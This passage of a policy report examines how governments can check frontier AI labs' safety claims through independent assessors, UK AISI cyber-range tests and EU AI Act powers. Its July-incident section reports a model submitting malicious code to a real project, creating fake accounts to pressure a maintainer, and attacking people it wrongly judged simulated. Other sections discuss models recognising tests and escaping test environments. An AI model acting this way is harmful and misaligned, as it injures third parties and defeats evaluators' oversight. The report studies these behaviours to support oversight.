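An AI lab's silence is hard to interpret, because the lab can have a respectable reason for it, such as not helping attackers or competitors. Outsiders may also not know that a missing test exists. The economic argument that sellers will disclose voluntarily therefore works poorly for labs. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that if sellers can prove what they know at no cost, buyers should treat silence as bad news, which gives everyone except the worst seller a reason to disclose.

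Reputation still gives labs some reason to be candid. Research cited by Stelling and colleagues suggests companies often respond to public assessments when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. An omission can also come out later, as the August wording did once METR had seen both versions.

Labs also face legal liability. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that investors can sue under a central part of the main securities anti-fraud rule over a half-truth, a statement that misleads because of what it leaves out, but not over pure silence. Foreign governments read the same documents as American investors, so they benefit indirectly when labs fear such suits. The rule may also lead cautious labs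 to disclose less.

Omissions in labs' disclosures carry over into the summaries that governments with few technical staff rely on. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by some thirty countries, summarises research on the risks of general-purpose AI. The report can point out where the published evidence is thin or contradictory, but it has no power to demand a lab's records and can draw only on what labs and researchers have disclosed. If several labs leave similar failures out of their system cards, even a careful summary of those cards could give the impression that the labs' evidence agrees.

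### What assessors have seen so far

METR has read some of the material withheld from the public since at least 2025. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared the full and redacted drafts and provided more non-public evidence on request. METR concluded that the redactions were justified on balance. Anthropic again shared an unredacted text for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered a later model.

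In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risk that AI agents working inside the companies would act against their developers' wishes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes access to each company's most capable internal models, including the raw text of their step-by-step reasoning. The companies had to approve any non-public facts that METR disclosed. METR stated that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except in the places it marked.

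Reviews like these can expose a weak argument even when the assessor accepts its conclusion. In May 2026, METR reviewed what Anthropic had written about the risk of a catastrophe from automated AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that the company's report did not adequately support its conclusion, but agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence. The reviewers had read five passages that the public could not, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. A government with only the public report would not have had enough evidence to judge the conclusion.

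Anthropic withheld much more when METR asked how fast its research was going. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, reports that most of the staff who worked on it judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR could publish that conclusion freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

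The remaining evidence leaves much room for doubt. In METR's main analysis, a measure combining many benchmarks gave an acceleration of 1.9 times. Under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the same data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fitted about equally well. A foreign ministry could therefore read the public numbers as almost no acceleration or as nearly a tripling. METR settled on about two partly because of evidence the ministry cannot see, and acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

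This pattern suggests that redaction depends on the subject. An assessor can describe how a lab guards against sabotage with little harm to the lab, but details of how the lab speeds up research could help its competitors. Foreign governments may therefore find it hardest to get evidence on the subjects where labs compete.

### The terms of embedded assessment

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic began giving six METR staff standing access to its internal systems. The arrangement includes company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Akinai (2026), in the Japanese outlet Nihon Jiji Shimbun, describes their access as almost equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto what the METR staff publish, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but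 it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators. Evaluators other than METR get less access and more limited rights to publish.

METR began work on the acceleration study two months before these terms took effect, and Anthropic could redact any non-public information from it. The heavy redactions in November are therefore a warning about what a lab will do with a broad right to redact, but they don't show how it will use the narrower right in these terms.

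In November, OpenAI divided the work among METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research tests models for deception, Transluce builds tools for examining how models behave, and Goodfire studies models' internal workings. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

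Anthropic's arrangement looks better suited to finding things that nobody thought to ask about, because METR's staff can look around much as employees do. An agreed scope makes that harder. But four teams with different methods may catch one another's mistakes, and since METR works inside both companies, it may notice when one withholds something that the other shows. Delay matters to a foreign government because a late finding may concern a model that the lab has already replaced. ENISA, for example, was testing Mythos 5 when a newer version already existed.

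A third arrangement comes from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The signatories pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors may start work before those standards are settled.

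The accord could still bring outside scrutiny to companies that have had little of it. That will depend partly on the weakness Wang and colleagues found in the 2023 commitments, which did not require companies to show the public how they had kept their word. A company could keep its promise by hiring an auditor on time, even if it didn't let the auditor publish anything useful.

### What a foreign government can get from an assessor

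None of these arrangements gives a foreign government the right to have a question investigated. The lab and the assessor decide the scope, and foreign governments are not parties to the accord. A government can still suggest questions informally. METR is partnering with the UK's AI Security Institute and gives technical help to the European AI Office, so officials at both have contacts at METR. But METR can investigate a suggestion only as far as the lab allows. During the acceleration study, Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models itself.

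METR's rules limit what it can pass on. *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) sets out six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. METR is unlikely to tell a partner agency what it keeps from most of its own staff. But without such rules, labs would probably give fewer assessors access.

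Britain has tested whether a foreign public body can see the unredacted findings. In September the House of Commons committee for business and science invited four labs to give evidence. UK Parliament's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) lists the committee's possible questions, including whether companies should decide for themselves if their models need independent testing. On 27 November the committee asked Anthropic for METR's full acceleration report.

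Anthropic refused a week later. Its head for the UK and Ireland wrote in a letter, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), that the missing material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. The company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that withholding the evidence "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

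The committee's chair, the MP Liam Byrne, answered the same day. In his letter, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026), he accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material, but argued that this was no reason to keep it from a committee that would hold it in confidence. He asked for a copy on those terms by 11 December.

Byrne has the stronger argument about publication, since sharing a confidential copy doesn't give competitors the material. Anthropic could reply that every additional reader makes a leak more likely, and that it would then have to treat other parliaments the same way, but those are reasons to limit access to a secure reading room and a short list of readers. The first refusal is significant because Britain is unusually well placed to obtain the evidence. Its AI institute already works with Anthropic on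 model safety, and the company has a British office to write to. A country with neither would probably have less chance of seeing the evidence.

### How independent the assessors are

Governments that cannot see the evidence have to judge whether to trust the assessor. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to withdraw from the audit. Gyges also considers METR too small and points out that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors.

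METR is funded by donations, and its policy is to disclose any conflicts of interest it cannot remove. But labs give it free access to their models and computing credits, which it uses for both research and evaluations, so losing a lab's goodwill would hurt its work.

METR's conduct is better evidence of its independence than its funding is. It has said publicly that an Anthropic report failed to support its own conclusion, that the company's August wording was less informative than it could have been, and that Anthropic had removed most of the best evidence from the November study. METR also reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. An assessor that wanted only to please Anthropic would have published little of this. But none of these findings stood in the way of a major release,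 so they don't show what METR or Anthropic would do if one did.

A foreign government can therefore give METR's conclusions considerably more weight than a lab's own, though on many points it is relying on METR alone. It would help if two assessors separately reached the same result, or if others could repeat the tests. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. METR has released Hawk, its software for running large-scale evaluations, and the intended users include at least one government unit. An agency can use Hawk to test any model it has access to, but not the unreleased models that embedded assessors are there to examine.

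Even an independent assessor with good access may be unable to get a result. In June 2026 METR reported that it could not reliably measure one OpenAI model, probably GPT-5.6 Sol, whose pre-release evaluation appears in METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026). METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that a model can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. Once a model completes nearly everything in the test set, the estimate depends on a few very long tasks and on assumptions about still longer ones. New tasks are slow and expensive to make because somebody has to work through them to time them.

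An inconclusive evaluation should leave a regulator's estimate of the danger roughly unchanged, or raise it slightly if the model was too capable for the test. If METR's evaluation of a model were inconclusive, the lab could still truthfully write in its system card that METR had evaluated the model before release. Without METR's own account, a ministry in another country might assume the model had passed.

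## Tests by government AI institutes

If a lab hands over a model, a government can test it directly instead of relying on the word of the lab or an assessor. The best-known body that does this is the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside a government ministry. It has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. In April 2026 it gave other governments an account of Mythos Preview that did not come from Anthropic.

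### How an institute tests a foreign model

Before testing starts, the lab and the institute have to agree on which model the institute gets and for how long, how staff will keep it secure, and what they may publish. AISI has standing relationships with some labs, including one with Google DeepMind under a research memorandum. ENISA had to settle security terms with Anthropic before it could start.

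The institute then has to establish exactly what it has received. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), for example, explains that the two are the same underlying model with different safeguards. A test with the filters on measures what an ordinary customer can get out of the model. Turning them off is better for checking capability claims, because the test then measures what the model could do for somebody who had got past the filters.

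The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of public bodies from nine countries and the European Union. *Best Practice*, guidance it completed in July 2026, says evaluators should record whether a model's safeguards were on or off. It also warns that a provider may serve a model in a weakened state, for example by compressing it to save computing power. To check for this, it recommends running a few questions first and comparing the scores with those the developer reports. This catches accidents better than deceit, because the lab supplies both the model and the reference scores.

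AISI tested Mythos Preview on capture-the-flag challenges and cyber ranges. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Each challenge tests one skill. A cyber range is a simulated network where the model has to carry out many steps in sequence, as a real attacker would. AISI's main range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of a whole corporate network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it.

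Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's full ability. A badly worded instruction or a small computing budget can make a capable model look weak, so evaluators adjust the set-up to get the best performance they can. But if they tune their prompts on the same questions they use for the reported score, that score will overstate the model's ability. The Network suggests exploring with two to five questions, tuning on 70–80% of the set and keeping the remaining 20–30% unseen for the final score.

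The results of hacking tests depend heavily on the computing budget. AISI allowed each attempt on its ranges up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit. At the prices Anthropic set for Glasswing members, one attempt using the full budget would cost a paying customer between $2,500 and $12,500, before any discount for repeated text. A small country's institute could afford ten such attempts, but perhaps not ten for every model and every risk.

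Before reporting results, evaluators read transcripts of what the model did, because an average score would not reveal whether it cheated. For instance, a model can score well by finding a solution file left in the test environment.

### What AISI found in April and May

Mythos Preview solved 73% of AISI's expert-level challenges, none of which any model had solved before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish the range "The Last Ones", which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It failed to finish a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* cautions that this failure is weak evidence about the model's ability to attack such equipment, because the model got stuck in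 the ordinary office-network part of the range.

With only ten attempts, a model that finishes three could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. But for a government deciding how fast to patch, the exact rate matters less than the fact that the model can succeed at all, because an attacker can try again.

AISI also noted that its ranges, unlike real networks, have no defenders watching and do not penalize a model for setting off alarms. It concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but it could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

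A month later AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that it finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. The rise from three to six on The Last Ones is weak evidence by itself that the newer version is better, because chance would produce a rise at least that large nearly one time in five if the two versions were equally good. Finishing Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, is stronger evidence.

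AISI has used the same tests since 2023, according to Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*, so it can also measure trends. In November 2025 it estimated that models' hacking abilities were doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both far exceeded even the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. AISI could not tell whether this was a new trend or a single jump. No lab's system card gives a foreign government quite this sort of evidence, because a lab mostly compares its own models on tests it chose.

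### The July incident

Over four days in July, AISI made 122 attempts with seven models on two cyber ranges, and investigators later found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of those runs, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. AISI had given the models internet access to provide the tools a real attacker has. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted.

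AISI published an incident report in August and paused its highest-risk hacking tests. By 1 October it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reviewed how it designs tests, and it was resuming most of its work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in early September, during the pause, so AISI could not have run its riskiest hacking tests on that model straight away even if it had received it. Any state that wants to test such models will need containment at least as good as AISI's new arrangements, which AISI built with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

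After the incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the test in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often concluded, for bad reasons, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree.

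Anthropic ran its own analysis, and both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree about whether newer models did better because training had improved them or because they had recognised the test. A government that had only the lab's analysis would not know about this disagreement.

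### Why Britain got access

One common explanation is that labs trust a tester that does not regulate them. AISI cannot fine a lab or order a model off the market. The European Commission enforces the EU's AI Act, so a lab that gives an EU body a dangerous model may be handing over evidence against itself. A lab's lawyers might reasonably prefer the British arrangement, and its engineers might reasonably talk more freely under it.

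The explanation fits Britain's long record of voluntary access, but it is incomplete. OpenAI gave its models to EU authorities in May, despite facing the same law as Anthropic. AISI could also offer several years of comparable results and staff who could find problems the lab had missed. Britain's close intelligence ties with the United States probably helped too, given how much weight Anthropic put on Washington's approval.

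Events in September showed that a lab's trust in AISI does not guarantee the institute access to its models. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic had withheld the model, bypassing AISI for the first time. AISI had no more regulatory power than in April, but the White House's position had changed, and its Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic to wait for American tests. According to Stan, an official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". AISI still tested OpenAI's Astra in early September, around its release, which is consistent with that policy if American testers saw Astra first.

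*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the request also affected Claude Opus 5.5 and two OpenAI models that came out on 22 September. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) describes British fears that only Washington would review frontier models. On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed course and that labs could again share models with AISI before release. The White House and the labs did not immediately comment, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). If the report is right, AISI, the best-placed foreign tester, lost its early access and regained it within weeks without either country changing a law.

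Posing no threat to labs also has a drawback. If AISI finds that a model is too dangerous to release, it can tell the lab, ministers and the public, but it cannot stop the release.

Any institute can download and test an open-weight model without the developer's permission, because the weights are public. AISI found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking ability of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. By testing such models, a country that Anthropic and OpenAI both turn away can still estimate roughly what their models could do about half a year ago. It would learn little about the two companies' safeguards, because these differ from one developer to another.

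### What ENISA can test

ENISA has had Mythos 5 since at least September. It had already received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to The New Indian Express. In principle, it can now compare models from the two leading American labs on the same tasks.

The Commission's announcement named the models but not the tests. ENISA could be measuring how well Mythos 5 attacks a simulated network, as AISI did, or using it to look for flaws in European software, which is the purpose of Glasswing. Only the first would help the EU check Anthropic's claims in general, though the second could get flaws fixed within weeks.

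ENISA's results will also lag behind Anthropic's newest models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, dated nine days before the Commission's announcement, reports that it matched or beat Mythos 5 across the company's hacking tests. Mythos 5.2 followed in November. These later models can therefore probably do at least as much as ENISA finds Mythos 5 can do.

### The international Network

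Most governments have neither AISI's access nor ENISA's. Some of them belong to the Network, which the US institute founded in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, India and Brazil are not members, and Germany is represented only through the EU.

The Network began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, its members dropped "safety" from the name and Britain became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The British announcement presents the change as a sharper focus on the science of measurement. NIST, the US standards agency that houses the American institute, gives a more political account in *International Network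 for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), where it promised to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network and to promote practices that reflect American values. Other members can share those aims and still want evidence about American companies that the US government would rather not share with them.

The members have run three joint testing exercises, mainly to compare methods. In November 2024 several institutes ran the same tests on Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, covering academic knowledge, invented facts and performance in different languages. They found that small differences in set-up could change the scores.

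In February 2025, government AI institutes tested the safeguards of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Farsi and Telugu. The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, and automated graders sometimes disagreed with human graders. The differences between languages matter to a country whose citizens use a model in a language its developer hardly tested.

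The July 2025 exercise tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on hacking. The institutes used public tests on both open and closed models, and focused on methodological problems rather than on which model did best.

The best-practice document of July 2026 continues this work. It covers automated tests of what a model can do, and advises evaluators to set their objective beforehand, keep full logs, run several trials per question and report the uncertainty in their results. It leaves out tests of safeguards, agents and how a model tends to behave. These kinds of test mattered most for Mythos, because AISI used its ranges to test an agent and the July investigation concerned the model's behaviour. The Network plans to turn to agents next, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in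 AI measurement* (2026).

A small institute may find the papers that individual members published alongside it more useful. France's institute advises evaluators with little money to first ask what decision a test will inform and which results would change that decision. It then advises starting with cheap tests that show whether a closer look is worthwhile.

### Whether members share findings

The Network's publications all concern methods, tools or tests that its members ran together. None describes how a member could share confidential findings about a lab's model with the others. In early 2026, members still listed what evaluators should share as an open question in AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Canada's institute has since argued in a paper that evaluators should be as open as possible about aims and methods, but withhold details such as dangerous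 datasets and working jailbreaks. That paper is about what evaluators should publish, not how governments could share findings privately.

Members may exchange more in private, but two-country agreements look like a more likely route for sharing information. According to AISI, the British and Australian institutes agreed in May 2026 to share research findings, and in June Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on working together. Even under such agreements, a lab's terms may forbid AISI to pass on what it learned from an unreleased model. AISI has a reason to follow those terms strictly, because after a leak it could lose the voluntary access its work depends on.

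Membership did not bring access to models either. The EU had belonged to the Network for well over a year when Anthropic announced Mythos, and it still had to negotiate its own access. For Kenya, the Network's practical value is that Kenyan staff learn how to run good tests and judge tests run by others. Most of what they know about Mythos is what AISI has made public.

### Why a good test can still mislead

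A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. AISI found that two Anthropic models refused to help with AI safety research much less often than earlier ones. It did not conclude that the two models would never undermine such work in real use, because it had tried only a limited number of scenarios and could not rule out that the models had recognised the evaluation.

Anthropic has tried to measure test awareness by looking inside the model. In one audit, 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2 were scored as showing signs of test awareness connected to a concrete choice the model made, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic hardly estimates how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. An institute that can only send prompts to a model cannot repeat the measurement.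 It can search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but finding none does not prove that the model didn't notice the test.

A model can behave worse when it believes it is being tested, so its behaviour in real use will not always be worse than in tests. In the July incident, Mythos 5 attacked real people partly because it had concluded that they were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning suggests that it believed nothing was real. Otherwise a lab could dismiss almost any alarming result by saying that the model thought it was in a test.

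Weak elicitation affects capability tests more predictably, by making a model look less capable than it is. A success shows that the model can do a task under the test conditions, but a failure may only mean that the testers gave it too few tokens or the wrong tools. Governments should therefore believe an alarming capability result more readily than a reassuring one, provided the testers have checked for cheating.

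Test results can also become outdated when a lab changes a model or its safeguards. AISI's April and May results both concern a model called Mythos Preview, but a ministry that read only the April report would have believed that the model could not finish Cooling Tower. Anthropic's filters for Fable 5.1 allow any user to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which Fable 5's filters were designed to block. If a tester had correctly confirmed the block in July, that finding would no longer have applied to the public model by September.

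### What 300 clean trials establish

Suppose an institute sends a model 300 independent requests for help with a cyberattack, with the safeguards on, and the model refuses every one. The institute has seen no failures, but the failure rate need not be zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failure in 300 trials is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 300 times. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

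(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 1%. If the true rate were higher, the institute would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures. Dividing three by the number of trials approximates this bound well when there are more than about thirty trials.

| Independent trials, no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
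|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Whether 1% is low enough depends on how many people use the model. If users send a million similar requests, a 1% failure rate means 10,000 answers that the safeguards should have stopped. The top row matters for expensive tests such as cyber ranges, because a model that fails all ten attempts might still have a success rate of about one in four.

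The trials also have to be independent. If the institute wrote 30 requests and sent each one ten times, it may have learned little more than it would have from 30 trials, and the bound could be nearer 10% than 1%.

The bound covers only requests like those in the test. If all 300 were in English, it does not apply to requests in Kiswahili. It also does not apply to an attacker who keeps trying new phrasings until one works. Such an attacker might find a jailbreak that succeeds nearly every time, even if the 300 refusals were genuine.

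## Documents and access demanded by law

AISI and ENISA tested American models because the labs agreed, but since 2 August 2026 the European Union's AI Act has let the Commission demand documents about a general-purpose model, demand access to the model itself, and fine a lab that refuses or gives a misleading answer. South Korea has a much weaker law of the same kind. California, home to several of the leading labs, requires them to publish some safety documents and send others only to the state.

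### How a demand reaches a lab in California

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* reproduces Article 54 of the EU AI Act, which requires a developer outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it before putting a general-purpose AI model on the EU market. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, can write to the representative as well as, or instead of, the lab. It might do so to find out whether a Californian lab properly tested a new model's hacking ability before selling it in Europe. The representative must keep a copy of the model's technical documentation for ten years. If it has reason to think the lab is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why.

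The AI Office will probably start by talking with labs. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls technical talks its "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where talks are not enough.

The first of those powers is to request documents and information under Article 91 of the AI Act. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, specify what it wants, set a deadline and warn of the fines for a misleading answer. It can ask for the records the Act already requires a lab to keep and anything else it needs to judge whether the lab is complying. The lab may answer through its lawyers but stays responsible for what they write.

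A well-written request can get round the main weakness of system cards. For example, a lab that ran six hacking tests and published the three best results would have to list all six if the AI Office asked for every test it ran. The AI Office would still be relying on the lab to list them truthfully, but the lab could be fined if it didn't.

If the answers aren't enough to show whether the lab is complying, the AI Office can evaluate the lab's model under Article 92. It can also do so to investigate an EU-wide risk, for instance after an alert from the 60 independent experts listed in the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. In either case, it must first consult a board of member state representatives.

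*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists what the Commission can ask for, including the source code, the model's weights, the computers it runs on, and the means to inspect and change the model's internal state while it is running. The Commission can ask for as much access as the lab's own employees have. It can also make the lab switch off logging, so that the lab does not see what the testers try. An evaluator with this access could look inside a model for signs that it recognises a test.

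The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the work, but it must consider any contracts they had with the lab, or with other providers, over at least the previous twelve months. This requirement could rule out some of the people who know the models best. Marius Hobbhahn, for example, sits on the Scientific Panel and co-founded Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's embedded assessors.

The AI Act does not let Commission officials enter a lab's offices or formally interview its staff, which they can do to companies covered by the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. If managers overruled a failed release test in a meeting and nobody recorded the decision, a request for documents would not uncover it.

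### The maximum fine

Article 101 caps fines at 3% of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a lab with €40 billion in turnover, the maximum is therefore

0.03 × €40 billion = €1.2 billion.

The €15 million figure applies only to companies with less than €500 million in turnover. Article 101 sets the same cap whether a lab breaks its safety duties, ignores a request, answers misleadingly or refuses access to a model. By contrast, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower cap for refusing information or access, at 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, which would be €400 million for this lab.

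If the lab thought it had a 10% chance of being caught in a lie, the expected fine would be at most €120 million, roughly its average daily revenue. It would probably be lower, because the Commission must keep fines proportionate and the EU's Court of Justice can reduce them. An evaluation, or the threat of one, raises the chance of a lie being caught and so makes written answers more credible too.

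Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a lab only for acting intentionally or negligently, so it cannot fine a lab that took care but still missed a danger.

### Who sees the answers

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 78* gives the Act's rules on confidentiality. The Commission may request only data that is strictly necessary. It must protect trade secrets and source code, and delete the data once it no longer needs it. These duties weaken the usual argument for withholding sensitive material. Anthropic refused to show a House of Commons committee the unredacted METR study of how fast its research was going. The AI Office could demand the same study if it needed it to judge whether Anthropic was managing the risks of automated AI research, and Anthropic would find it much harder to refuse.

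Confidentiality also means that other governments learn little from the EU's inquiries. But Article 78 lets the Commission share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have an agreement that protects it well enough. A country like Brazil or Australia may find it easier to negotiate such an agreement than to get the same documents from a lab. The clause refers to "regulatory authorities", which might exclude Britain's AISI because it is not a regulator.

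### What the Code of Practice makes labs report

The AI Act states labs' duties in broad terms, such as assessing and reducing systemic risks. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how a lab can meet them. Christoph lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, and names Meta as the most prominent company that did not sign. According to the Commission's guidelines, companies that don't sign can expect more requests for information.

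Signatories send the AI Office their full safety frameworks, including parts they leave out of the public versions. By the time they release one of the most advanced models in the EU, they must also give the AI Office a Model Report. The report explains why the lab considers the risks acceptable and gives the test results, safeguards and outside evaluations behind that judgment. It must include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, which makes it harder for the lab to show only flattering transcripts.

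The Code also sets deadlines for a first report on a serious incident, counted from the day the lab learns of its model's involvement.

| Type of incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

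OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach at least four weeks after documenting it internally. Under the five-day rule, a lab would have to report a comparable breach to the AI Office within the first week. The Code does not guarantee that the victim would be told as quickly.

Labs have some freedom to decide which incidents are serious enough to report. OpenAI reported one of its 2026 incidents, a break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face, to the AI Office. A Commission spokesman confirmed to Euractiv that the company filed no formal report on another, which involved the software registry RubyGems (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). Euractiv notes that the Act is unclear about how severe an incident must be, and suggests that OpenAI may be reading the duty to report narrowly.

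### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission sent its first formal requests within a month of getting its powers. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that they had gone to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The Commission asked how labs secure their models, whether they allow independent testing and how they monitor models after release, according to Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*.

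In October the inquiry narrowed to the summer's incidents, in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) was the first to report this. Both labs had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). It wanted more detail about the breaches and wanted to know whether they had affected any organisation based in the EU.

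Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission could open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January. Two days later, the Commission still said publicly that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

Under the implementing regulation, the Commission can demand documents and model access without opening formal proceedings, and in an emergency it can temporarily block a model. It has to open formal proceedings to fine a lab. Before imposing the fine, it must send the lab its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply.

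The statement also implies that the Commission had not demanded access to either lab's models under Article 92. ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by then, but under an agreement with Anthropic. In the incident inquiry, the Commission could punish a false answer but had not yet used its power to run its own tests.

One reason may be a lack of staff. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), about one for each company that received a request in August. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

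### Models still in testing

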